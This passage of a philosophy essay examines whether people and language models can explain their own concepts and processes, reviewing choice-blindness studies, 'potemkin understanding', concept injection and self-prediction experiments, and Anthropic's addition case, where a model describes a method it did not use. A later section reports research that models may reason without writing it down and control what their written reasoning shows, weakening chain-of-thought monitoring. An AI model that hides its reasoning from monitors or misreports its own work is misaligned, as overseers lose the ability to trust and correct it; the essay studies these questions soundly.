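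Burge's patient was in a similar position, since he had a doctor he could ask. The experiments also support Greenberg's reply to the suggestion that Newton was thinking with a placeholder. If people routinely overestimate how well they understand their own words, they often won't realize that they need a placeholder.

But someone who overestimates her understanding of a word may also use it badly. If the shopper can't explain how yams differ from sweet potatoes, she may bring home the wrong one. A better test of Burge's view would be to ask the same people to sort the vegetables and then explain how they did it. The results would support his view only if people sorted well but explained badly.

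### Why people chose what they chose

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) tested whether people know what influences their judgments. In one study, 52 shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when the interviewer asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone said no when he asked directly whether it might have mattered.

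In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words and then did a word-association task. Some of the pairs were hints for that task. For example, students who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the hints doubled the frequency of the intended answers, from 10% to 20%. The students could remember nearly all the word pairs, but they almost never gave them as reasons for their answers, instead saying things like "My mother uses Tide." Such reasons may have been correct for many of them, since about half of those who gave the intended answer would probably have given it without the hint.

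An older experiment by Norman Maier avoids that problem. People had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to hold at once. The solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When someone was stuck, Maier would casually set a cord in motion, and the person usually solved the problem within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even after persistent questioning. Before giving the real hint, Maier showed some people a useless one by twirling a weight on a cord. They all said that the useless hint had helped and the real one had not.

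Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgments by working out what would plausibly have caused them, much as an outsider would. Such explanations can be correct, but introspection isn't what makes them correct. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their studies can't tell us how often people are wrong in daily life. (They weren't very good at choosing. Most of the influences they expected to matter had no effect.)

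*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) criticizes them for reviewing earlier research selectively and neglecting *demand characteristics*, the cues that lead participants to say what they think an experimenter wants to hear. It also objects to one of their main arguments, that participants can't be introspecting if outsiders give the same explanations. This objection seems right. If a man remembers that he skipped lunch because he was busy, and his wife guesses the same reason from his calendar, their agreement doesn't show that he was guessing too.

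Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005) found that people will explain choices they didn't make. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but in three trials he used a card trick to hand over the other one. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, people failed to notice 87% of the swaps at the time, and about 70% were still undetected at the end. Some participants justified their choice by mentioning features that only the rejected face had.

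Other researchers have found this *choice blindness* many times, including in studies of consumer preferences, moral decisions and reports of symptoms. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that comparisons have found no significant difference between swapped and ordinary trials in how certain, specific and emotional people's explanations were. This similarity isn't much evidence about whether people also invented the ordinary explanations, because true and false explanations can sound equally sincere.

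People may also notice and respond to a swap without reporting it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence from pupil size and behavior that people covertly detect some differences between what they chose and what they received. If so, the original figures overstate how blind people are to the swaps.

None of these experiments tests whether people can explicate a concept. A shopper might know exactly what makes stockings good, such as an even knit and strong seams, but be wrong about why she picked the pair on the right. The faces are a slightly harder case, because "I chose her for her smile" gives a reason for the choice and also suggests what makes a face attractive. Still, a man who correctly believes that smiles make faces attractive could be wrong that a smile influenced his choice.

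The results matter more for critical reasoning, which often involves working out why one believes something. If a juror was persuaded by a witness's expensive suit but thinks his testimony persuaded her, she may carefully recheck the testimony and fail to correct her mistake. She could make this error even if she understood every concept involved perfectly.

In the experiments in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, people who tried to explain in detail how a policy works realized that they understood it less well than they had thought, and their views became more moderate. Listing reasons for supporting or opposing the policy had neither effect. Evidently, someone can have plenty of reasons for her view of a policy without noticing that she can't explain how the policy works.

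### Models that define a concept and misapply it

Euthyphro's case makes it natural to assume that someone who can define a concept can also use it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this is true of language models. The title refers to Potemkin villages, which were fronts with nothing behind them.

One argument starts from the observation that teachers can detect a misunderstanding with a few questions, because human misunderstandings follow patterns. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake when defining a haiku, writing one, and judging other people's.

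Mancoridis and colleagues make this precise by treating an *interpretation* of a concept as a function that marks each relevant definition or example as correct or incorrect. Let *c* be the correct interpretation. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions, *S*, such that for any interpretation *f* a human might have:

if *f*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *c*.

A person who answers all the keystone questions correctly must understand the concept. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it answers them all correctly but still interprets the concept incorrectly in other cases.

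Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as their keystones, asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, including *slant rhyme*, *Nash equilibrium* and *sunk cost fallacy*. The models were DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2-VL. Their definitions were correct 94.2% of the time.

The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, in three ways:

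- *Classifying* meant judging whether something was an example of the concept. The reported failure rate was 0.55, on a scale where 1 is as bad as guessing. Since guessing gives the wrong answer half the time, the models were wrong in about 27% of cases.
- *Generating* meant producing an example that satisfied extra conditions. The models failed 40% of the time.
- *Editing* meant changing something so that it became an example of the concept or stopped being one. The models failed 40% of the time here as well.

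In one case, GPT-4o clearly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it had to write lines in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme, then correctly judged that they didn't.

This example is striking because the model got only the writing wrong, after getting the explanation and the judgment right. Other failures are harder to interpret. Some of the game theory tasks asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes (those where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse), and sometimes with no number repeated. A student who understood Pareto optimality could easily make a mistake on that. For the psychological concepts, the models had to decide whether the writers of Reddit posts showed particular biases, and the correct answer was the one most of three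 psychologists had given. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never failed to generate or edit examples of these biases, but it disagreed with the psychologists about 31% of the time. It may have misunderstood the biases, or some of the posts may have been unclear.

In a second test, which didn't rely on outside judges, a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then judged its own work in a separate conversation. Inconsistency averaged 0.22 on a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is no better than chance. GPT-4o scored 0.64, while o3-mini, a model trained to reason step by step before answering, scored 0.03.

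In a related test, models wrote new questions, answered them, and graded the answers. Claude described two people, A and B, where A's father's grandfather was the brother of B's mother's grandfather, and said they would be third cousins. This was correct, because their great-grandfathers were brothers, but Claude then marked the answer wrong. It had just answered a question about second cousins correctly, so it had some grasp of cousin relationships but didn't apply it reliably.

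All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and AI has improved so much since then that we can infer little about current models from these failure rates. The rhyme scheme example still shows that a system can produce a correct definition without being able to use the concept properly.

Mancoridis and colleagues think people differ from language models in this respect. They say their examples include mistakes no human who understood the concept would make, but they didn't give the tasks to a comparison group of people. Students can memorize definitions they can't apply. A medical student might recite the definition of sepsis and miss it in her first patient. If so, giving a correct definition doesn't show that a person understands the concept either.

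Mancoridis and colleagues anticipate this worry, and mention a student who can state the quadratic formula but hasn't yet applied it. They therefore tried counting only cases where a model had also classified several examples correctly. In those cases, the models were only modestly more likely to get ten further questions right. But ten out of ten is a demanding standard. Someone with an independent 90% chance of getting each question right would meet it only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

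### Models that use grammar better than they judge it

Language models can also be better at using a rule than at answering questions about it. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compares two measures of a model's grammar, one based on the probabilities the model assigns to text and the other on its answers to direct questions about grammar. The difference in accuracy is the *inarticulate gap*.

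Some of the gap comes from the format of the questions. Models trained only to continue text may do badly simply because they haven't been trained to answer questions. In the languages with the most training text, the gap was 47 percentage points for the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models of this kind and 7 for the largest. But a gap remains in models with further training, mainly in languages with a lot of available text.

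These models resemble a native speaker who never says "the dogs barks" but hesitates when a teacher asks her whether the phrase is correct. They don't quite resemble Newton, because judging a sentence is easier than explicating a grammatical concept. A model could correctly classify every sentence as grammatical or ungrammatical and still be unable to define a subject or a verb.

### What the gaps mean for the requirement

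Burge and Gertler would both expect that people can use a concept well but explain it badly, so the experiments don't favor either of them.

Models can define a concept correctly and still misapply it, which shows that a correct definition isn't *sufficient* for grasping the concept. The explicatory requirement could still be true, because it says only that explication is *necessary* for rational thought. A defender might also deny that the models explicated anything. The sofa doubter can recite the dictionary definition of a sofa without accepting it, and perhaps a model that repeats a definition from its training data is doing something just as shallow. That's a fair point, but if explicating a concept requires being able to apply it, it's harder to argue that the explaining is what makes someone's thinking rational.

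A philosopher could accept all these results and still hold the requirement as an *ideal*. On this view, a perfectly rational thinker could explicate all her concepts, and the rest of us fall short of perfect rationality to the extent that we can't. Experiments on what people do can't refute this, just as finding that everyone has some inconsistent beliefs wouldn't show that inconsistency is harmless. Even if the ideal is correct, the judge's thirty years of sensible rulings could still be very rational by ordinary standards.

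But she would have to explain why explication belongs in the ideal. Consistency belongs there because if two beliefs contradict each other, at least one of them is false. Nothing similar follows from being unable to explain what expected utility is. She might answer that explaining improves our thinking, and some evidence supports this. Meyers and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who tried to explain why items belonged to a category were more likely to discover the subtle rule behind it than people who carefully described the items. But good eyesight and a long memory also improve our thinking, and we don't call a judge less rational because she needs glasses to read the evidence.

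## Do language models' self-descriptions reflect their internal states?

When asked how it wrote a poem or did a sum, a language model will usually give a fluent answer, but that answer may not be true. Mancoridis and colleagues found that models could define a concept correctly and still misapply it, so a model's fluent account of its own workings could also have little to do with them.

A *self-description* is a model's statement about its own internal states or processes. In different experiments, researchers ask a model to name something going on inside it, predict what it would do, or explain how it reached an answer. Of these, only explaining looks much like explication. The baseball novice can name her thought and predict that she'd say "the ninth" if asked which inning it was, but she can't explain what an inning is.

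Explaining one's own processing is different from explicating a concept. Someone could explicate *sum* perfectly without knowing what happens in her brain when she adds.

### What counts as introspection?

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a deliberately undemanding definition of introspection. A model's report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model, and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They write "internal" instead of "mental" so that the definition doesn't presuppose consciousness, which people associate with mental states.

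In the first of their two examples, Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. It listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and claimed to have "read the poem aloud several times", which it had no way of doing. Some of the other steps might correspond loosely to something in the model, but Comșa and Shanahan think it was most likely imitating the way human writers talk about their work, so they don't count this as introspection.

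The other example concerns *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. An older Gemini model running at a low temperature estimated that its temperature was "relatively low", explaining that its recent answers had been consistent and focused. When the temperature was set high, the model gave a rambling answer and denied having such a setting. Comșa and Shanahan count the correct answer as a minimal case of introspection, since the temperature affected the model's words and the words affected its estimate.

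But anyone who read those words could have made the same estimate, so the model didn't need privileged access to make it. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives hunger as an example of such access, since you can feel your own hunger but others have to infer it from your behavior. It also reports an objection from Siyuan Song and colleagues, who noticed that a model generally reports a low temperature after someone asks it for a "factual" sentence, apparently because it goes by how sober the sentence sounds. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Song and colleagues also found that models predict their own temperature no better than they predict other models' temperatures.

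Comșa and Shanahan could reply, correctly, that people also learn about themselves in this way, like the woman whose sister pointed out that she always hurried to the library. But that woman learned only what her sister could have told her.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets a higher standard with four criteria:

- *Accuracy.* The description must be true.
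- *Grounding.* The description must depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model might correctly call itself a transformer (the usual design for language models) only because its training taught it to.
- *Internality.* This causal influence must not pass through the model's own earlier output. The temperature estimate fails here.
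- *Metacognitive representation.* The model must register the fact about its state before or while it reports it, instead of just turning the state into words.

Lindsey explains the last criterion with an example. Suppose researchers ask a model what it is thinking about while stimulating the parts that make the word "love" more likely. The model begins with "I am thinking about", a natural way to start, and the stimulation then supplies "love". The answer is correct, but the model didn't register anything about its state until it produced the word.

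This is a little like Burge's inclusion theory, on which Oscar can correctly judge that he is thinking a thought without first inspecting it. If Burge is right, people have a basic kind of self-knowledge without doing what Lindsey's last criterion seems to require. The criterion is still sensible for experiments on models, because a model could produce the sentence "I am thinking about love" without judging anything.

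### Injecting a concept

To check whether a self-description is true, researchers need to know what is going on inside the model. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, dealt with this by putting something there himself. The method, *concept injection*, works roughly as follows:

1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and record its *activations*, the numbers that make up its internal processing, at one of its layers.
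2. Subtract the average activations for the same prompt with other words in place of "bread". The remaining list of numbers, or *vector*, represents what is distinctive about bread.
3. In a new conversation, explain to the model that researchers can inject thoughts into it. Ask whether it detects one and, if so, what the thought is about.
4. Add the bread vector to the model's activations as it processes the question and writes its answer.

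The last step replaces the activations **h** at the chosen layer with **h** + α**v**, where **v** is the vector and α sets the strength of the injection. A weak injection may have no noticeable effect, and a very strong one makes the model produce nonsense.

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model claimed to notice an injected thought before mentioning the concept, named the concept correctly, and gave a coherent answer. With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one, and neither did the other Claude models in public use. (If a model had a true false-alarm rate of 3%, it would still get through 100 trials without a false alarm about 5% of the time, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. But 3% is far below 20%.)

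The injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. To test this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model would normally answer "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. The injection might also make the model more likely to talk about bread, and lead it to claim it detected a thought about bread as a way of doing so. Lindsey therefore told the model to discuss any concept if it didn't detect an injection. It could then talk about bread either way, but it still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

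These results are hard to explain if models never have access to their own states. But the model failed on most trials. In one, it denied detecting an injection of "ocean" but mentioned that the ocean remained calm. Lindsey also warns that a successful trial verifies only that the model detected the injection and named the concept. The model may be making up any further details, such as that the thought felt like a gentle intrusion.

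Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the ones on choice blindness, in which people defended choices they hadn't made. He inserted an irrelevant word, such as "bread", as though the model had written it, and then asked whether the word was intentional. Unlike those people, the model normally answered that it was an accident. But if he also injected a vector representing "bread" into the model's activations from before the word appeared, the model was more likely to wrongly call the word intentional. So its answer seems to depend partly on its earlier internal states, not only on whether the word fits the conversation.

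### Noticing something without knowing what it is

The concept injection experiments test both whether a model notices an injection and whether it can identify the injected concept. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) separate these two abilities. They repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, two large models that anyone can download.

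Detection depended heavily on which layer Lederman and Mahowald injected a concept into. Counting only coherent answers, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of trials, and Llama in 4.3% to 31.7%. Neither model named the right concept in more than about 14% of trials at any layer. Neither claimed to detect an injection when there was none, although there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

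When Qwen named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time. Both models tended to guess common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the injected concept was. If they had partial access to the concept, one would expect their mistakes to be related to it, as when someone who has forgotten the word "trumpet" comes up with "trombone".

Three further experiments support the same conclusion. Putting the concept word into the conversation beforehand helped the models name the concept much more than it helped them detect the injection. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped injecting before Qwen began its answer, it detected the injection about as often, but at many layers it mentioned the concept much less. Qwen's correct guesses also tended to come later in the answer than "apple" did. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something unusual has happened and then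 guesses what it was, and that its correct guesses come from the injection pushing it to talk about the concept. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's view of how people explain their own judgments.

If that's right, these models have less self-knowledge than the baseball novice. She knows which thought she is having and just can't explain what it amounts to. Qwen often detects that a concept is present without identifying which one, much like someone who wakes up sure she has forgotten something important but has no idea what.

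Even the evidence for detection is weaker than the headline figures suggest. When Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen whether another model had received an injection, at many layers it answered "yes" as often as when they asked about Qwen itself. At one of the better layers, it claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials and affirmed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. Still, at the better layers it claimed to detect injections in itself more often than it made any of these other claims, and Lederman and Mahowald think the difference reflects real detection.

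Conversely, a model can deny an injection that detectably affects it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Kulveit and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into an earlier part of a conversation with a smaller Qwen model, which said it had detected nothing. But when they looked at which answer the model was leaning toward in its middle layers, they found clear signs of detection that faded in the final layers. When they gave the model accurate information about how AI introspection might work, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

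Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also think the model had information about *which* concept they had injected. They used nine concepts, so identifying one perfectly would take about 3.2 bits (log₂ 9). With the accurate prompt, the model's answers carried 1.05 bits, up from 0.61. That is too much to be noise, but it may not be introspection because, as Lederman and Mahowald object, an injection makes the model more likely to mention the concept whether or not it recognizes the concept as injected.

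In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Shiller reviewed a year of this research and repeated the experiments on a wide range of models. He calls the results "fairly messy". He thinks that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection, and that models' tendency to deny having mental states makes the results even harder to interpret. The most promising candidates for introspection are the leading companies' own models, which outsiders can't examine directly, so he puts the burden on those companies to show that their models are different.

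### Predicting one's own behavior

Earlier research tested self-knowledge without touching a model's internals. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could predict its own behavior better than another model could. If so, the first model might be using information that only it has.

Researchers asked models to predict how they would respond to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model might have to say whether it would give an odd or an even number if asked to continue a sequence, or what the second letter of its answer to another question would be. It had to reply without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then gave the model the original prompt in a separate conversation to check its prediction.

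Models were initially bad at predicting their own behavior, about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. After GPT-4o was trained on many examples of its own behavior, its accuracy on new sets of questions rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. But it might just have learned general facts about itself from the examples, as an outside observer could. So Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the first model's behavior. Llama 70B predicted its own behavior 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, even though GPT-4o was more capable and had seen the same examples.

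They then changed a model's behavior with further training that included no questions about itself. The model's predictions about itself shifted to match its new behavior, which suggests that it wasn't just repeating what it had learned about its earlier behavior.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might do this by *self-simulation*. Asked whether its answer would be even, it works out the answer internally and checks whether that is even. Similarly, Shoemaker's George says whether he believes that it's raining by considering whether it *is* raining. Only George can find out what George believes this way, even though he does it by thinking about the weather.

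Whether self-simulation counts as introspection depends on how introspection is defined. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient. Everything a model does depends on its internal states, so a task that depends on them may require only the processes the model uses to answer ordinary questions. A model that predicts its answer by starting to produce it might have privileged access without representing anything *about* its own states.

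The models also had trouble predicting features of longer outputs, such as stories, and their training didn't help them with other tasks that involved self-knowledge.

### Asking models about grammar

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise a different objection to Binder and colleagues. Any model resembles itself more closely than it resembles other models, so Llama's guesses about Llama might be better than GPT-4o's because they reflect Llama's own tendencies.

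Suppose a woman predicts what she'd order in a restaurant better than a stranger does. We can't tell whether she has consulted her own preferences or has just assumed that people like what she likes. A better test would compare her predictions of her order with her identical twin's. If hers are no better, we have less reason to think she has special access to her own preferences.

Song and colleagues had something close to twins, because their 21 models included versions that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. They tested the models on pairs of sentences in which one was grammatical and the other was slightly wrong. For each pair, they measured a model's preference in two ways. The *direct* measure compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the sentences *S*₁ and *S*₂:

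ΔDirect = log *P*(*S*₁) − log *P*(*S*₂).

The *prompted* measure, ΔMeta, came from asking the model questions such as which of two sentences was better English, and comparing the probabilities of its possible answers.

If a model *A* uses its own linguistic knowledge when it answers, its ΔMeta should match its own ΔDirect more closely than the ΔDirect of another model *B*, even a nearly identical one. Song and colleagues found no such advantage. How well *A*'s answers matched *B*'s probabilities depended on how similar the two models were, and *A*'s answers matched its own probabilities no better than that similarity would predict. They found the same result when they tested models' predictions of the next word.

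This is a strict test, because if two models have almost the same preferences, an accurate report of one model's preferences would match the other's almost as well, and the remaining difference could be too small to see. Another of their findings doesn't depend on comparing similar models. All the models judged grammar better than chance by both measures, but the two measures agreed only weakly, scoring about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. So a model's stated judgment that a sentence is ungrammatical doesn't seem to report the same knowledge the model uses when it writes.

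Neither study shows that models always have privileged access or that they never do. Binder and colleagues trained their models for the task, whereas Song and colleagues gave theirs no extra training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* seems justified in concluding that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favorable conditions, but isn't universal or reliable.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

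None of these experiments required a model to explain anything. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examines what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it adds 36 and 59. Its method breaks the model's activity into interpretable parts and traces how they influence one another.

Researchers found that the model added the two numbers along two parallel paths. One estimated that the answer was around 92. The other used the numbers' last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ended in 5. The model then combined these results to get 95, the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5.

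When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the method that children learn at school, which is to add the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carry the 1, and then add the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). This method is correct, but it isn't the one the model used.

The researchers suggested that the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, but had to learn to add without being shown how. Its self-description would then be true of people but not of the model, much like Gemini's claim to have read its poem aloud. By Lindsey's criteria, the description fails on accuracy, and probably on grounding too, because the model would presumably have described the schoolbook method whatever method it used.

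"How did you do that?" is ambiguous, but we could say that the model merely misunderstood it only if the model could also report how it really got its answer. A cashier might work out 36 + 59 by adding 60 to 36 and taking away 1. If a child asks how she did it, she might say to add the ones and carry, because she thinks the child wants to learn how to add. But she could say what she really did if the child insisted.

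### Training models to explain themselves

Perhaps models describe their processing badly because nobody has taught them to do it well. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tried to teach them. They used existing methods for analyzing models to work out the correct answers, then trained models to describe three things in ordinary language:

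- what information a particular internal feature represents
- how the model's internal activations affect one another
- which words in the input influenced the output.

After training on tens of thousands of examples, the models could answer some new questions of the same kinds. A model trained to explain itself generally did better than another model trained to explain it, even when the other model was much more capable. Li and colleagues think this is partly because a model has privileged access to its own internals.

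This is the most encouraging evidence that models could explain their own processing, but there are reasons for caution. The training can make a model's explanations only about as good as the analyses it learned from, which may be wrong or incomplete. The twin problem may also arise again, because a model that explains itself represents things the same way as the model it is explaining. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also reports that models can solve standard tests of this general sort without access to the internals they are supposed to describe.

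*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that an accurate self-report is often not enough to establish introspection, and that researchers also need evidence about the mechanism that produced it. In the addition example, they could change the path that computes the last digit and see whether the model's description of its method changes too.

Some internal states may be much easier to report than others. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small collection of patterns inside Claude, called the *J-space*. Each pattern is linked to a word and can be active even when Claude isn't writing that word. If someone asks Claude what it's thinking about, it names what is in the J-space, but it is less able to report on the rest of its processing. This might help explain why a model could name a concept correctly and still misdescribe how it adds numbers.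 Similarly, people can say that they are thinking about bread but not how they recognized the word "bread".

### Written reasoning

Many models now write out a *chain of thought* before they answer. This is a kind of self-description if readers take it as a record of how the model reached its answer. But the model also uses it to reach the answer, as a student uses figures in the margin to do long division. The student's figures can be useful evidence of her thinking because they are part of it rather than a description of it.

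OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that checking a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior can be far more effective than checking only its actions and final answers. So a model's written reasoning is often informative, even if its later account of that reasoning is not.

A model's written reasoning is informative only if the model does the relevant reasoning in writing and doesn't tailor what it writes to its readers. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues study both conditions by measuring how well models can solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what their written reasoning contains.

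Models that are better at predicting text after their initial training are also better at solving problems without written reasoning, and some changes to their design help too. Later training by trial and error, or on text written by other models, can give them more control over what they write. Wang and colleagues call these abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but conclude that as models become more intelligent, their written reasoning will become a less useful guide to what they do. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that models that predict text better also do more reasoning without writing it down, and calls on all the leading companies to publish how the two are related in their own models.

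The student's written working would become less informative in the same two ways, even if her answers were improving. As she got better at division, she would do more of it in her head. If she knew her teacher gave marks for neat working, she might also write out steps she hadn't used.

### What the philosophical views imply

Suppose a model has the concept of a sum but gives a false account of what a sum is. According to the explicatory requirement, this counts against the rationality of its thinking about sums.

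The addition example doesn't quite fit, because the model was wrong about its own processing and could probably have said correctly what a sum is. To count the mistake against the model, a defender of the requirement would also have to require that a rational thinker be able to explain *how* she reasons. That seems far too demanding. Few people could say how they know that 6 plus 9 is 15, and a person who remembered the answer but claims to have counted up from 9 hasn't added irrationally.

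On the view that rationality needs only first-order sensitivity to content, the model's answers need only respond properly to the numbers it is adding. If someone changes 36 to 37, the rough estimate should rise slightly, the last digit should become 6, and the answer should be 96. A model that adds reliably in this way meets this standard, even if it falsely says that it carried the 1.

The description could matter for critical reasoning. Suppose the model had answered 85, and someone asked it to find its mistake. If it relied on its own description, it might conclude that it had forgotten to carry the 1, though it had never carried anything and the real fault might have been a bad estimate of the size of the answer. It could still correct the answer by working through the sum again in writing, but its explanation of the error would be wrong, and it might make the same mistake again. Nisbett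 and Wilson's participants had the same difficulty when they gave reasons that hadn't influenced them.

Under either view, a self-description's fluency doesn't show that it is accurate. If rational thought requires explication, the explication has to be correct and the thinker has to be able to reach it by reflection. Gemini's six steps met neither condition. The first-order view doesn't require a self-description, so it gives us no reason to expect that a model that reasons well will describe itself well. Fluent denials can also be inaccurate, as when the Qwen model denied injections that its middle layers had registered.

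### Do models have thoughts to describe?

Applying either view to models assumes they have states with content. A temperature setting has no content, so a correct report of it isn't a report of a thought. The "bread" vector is a better candidate, but researchers gave it that name because they derived it from a prompt about bread and because it makes the model produce words about bread. These facts don't settle whether the vector *means* bread to the model, or means anything.

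Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system can't learn meaning from the form of language alone. They imagine two people, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it learns the patterns in the messages so well that it can cut in and pass for one of the islanders. When the other islander writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller think that a model trained only on text is in the same position. If they're right, a model that says it is thinking about bread isn't thinking about bread, just as Searle's man in the Chinese room isn't when he copies out the character for it.

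A skeptic can add that self-descriptions are especially poor evidence of content, because models learn from the great deal that people have written about their own thoughts and feelings. Comșa and Shanahan explain the elephant poem by saying that Gemini was playing the role of a human writer, but this explanation would apply just as well if the model had no thoughts.

The best replies to the octopus argument appeal to what models can do and how they are connected to the world. Many models now process images as well as text. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe systems that act, observe the effects of their actions and adjust what they do next, which the octopus couldn't do on land. Searle would object that this only gives the systems more symbols, but externalists can treat them differently from the octopus because they are connected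 to the world.

Externalists might even accept that the internal states of a model trained only on text have content. If Goldberg is right, the baseball novice can think about innings because she picked up the word from someone who knows the game. A model similarly learns the word "bread" from text written by millions of people who know what bread is. The comparison is imperfect because the novice intends to use the word as her companion does, and it isn't clear that a model intends anything.

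If externalists are right, studying a model's internals may not be enough to tell us what it is thinking about. A model on Twin Earth could have exactly the same activations as one on Earth, and its training text could look the same, even though the people who wrote that text were writing about XYZ rather than H2O. Researchers on both planets would find the same "water" vector, and each model would report that it was thinking about water. If the models have thoughts at all, both reports could be true, though they would be about different liquids. An internalist would say that the two models have the same thought, and that the researchers have found everything that matters to how either model reasons.

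Many self-descriptions can be accurate whether or not models have thoughts. A printer's low-ink warning is usually right and depends on how much ink is left, but nobody supposes that the printer has a concept of ink. A model's description of how it adds could be accurate in the same way, without the model having any concepts. The model would then have no thoughts to explicate, and the question of whether it was thinking rationally wouldn't arise.
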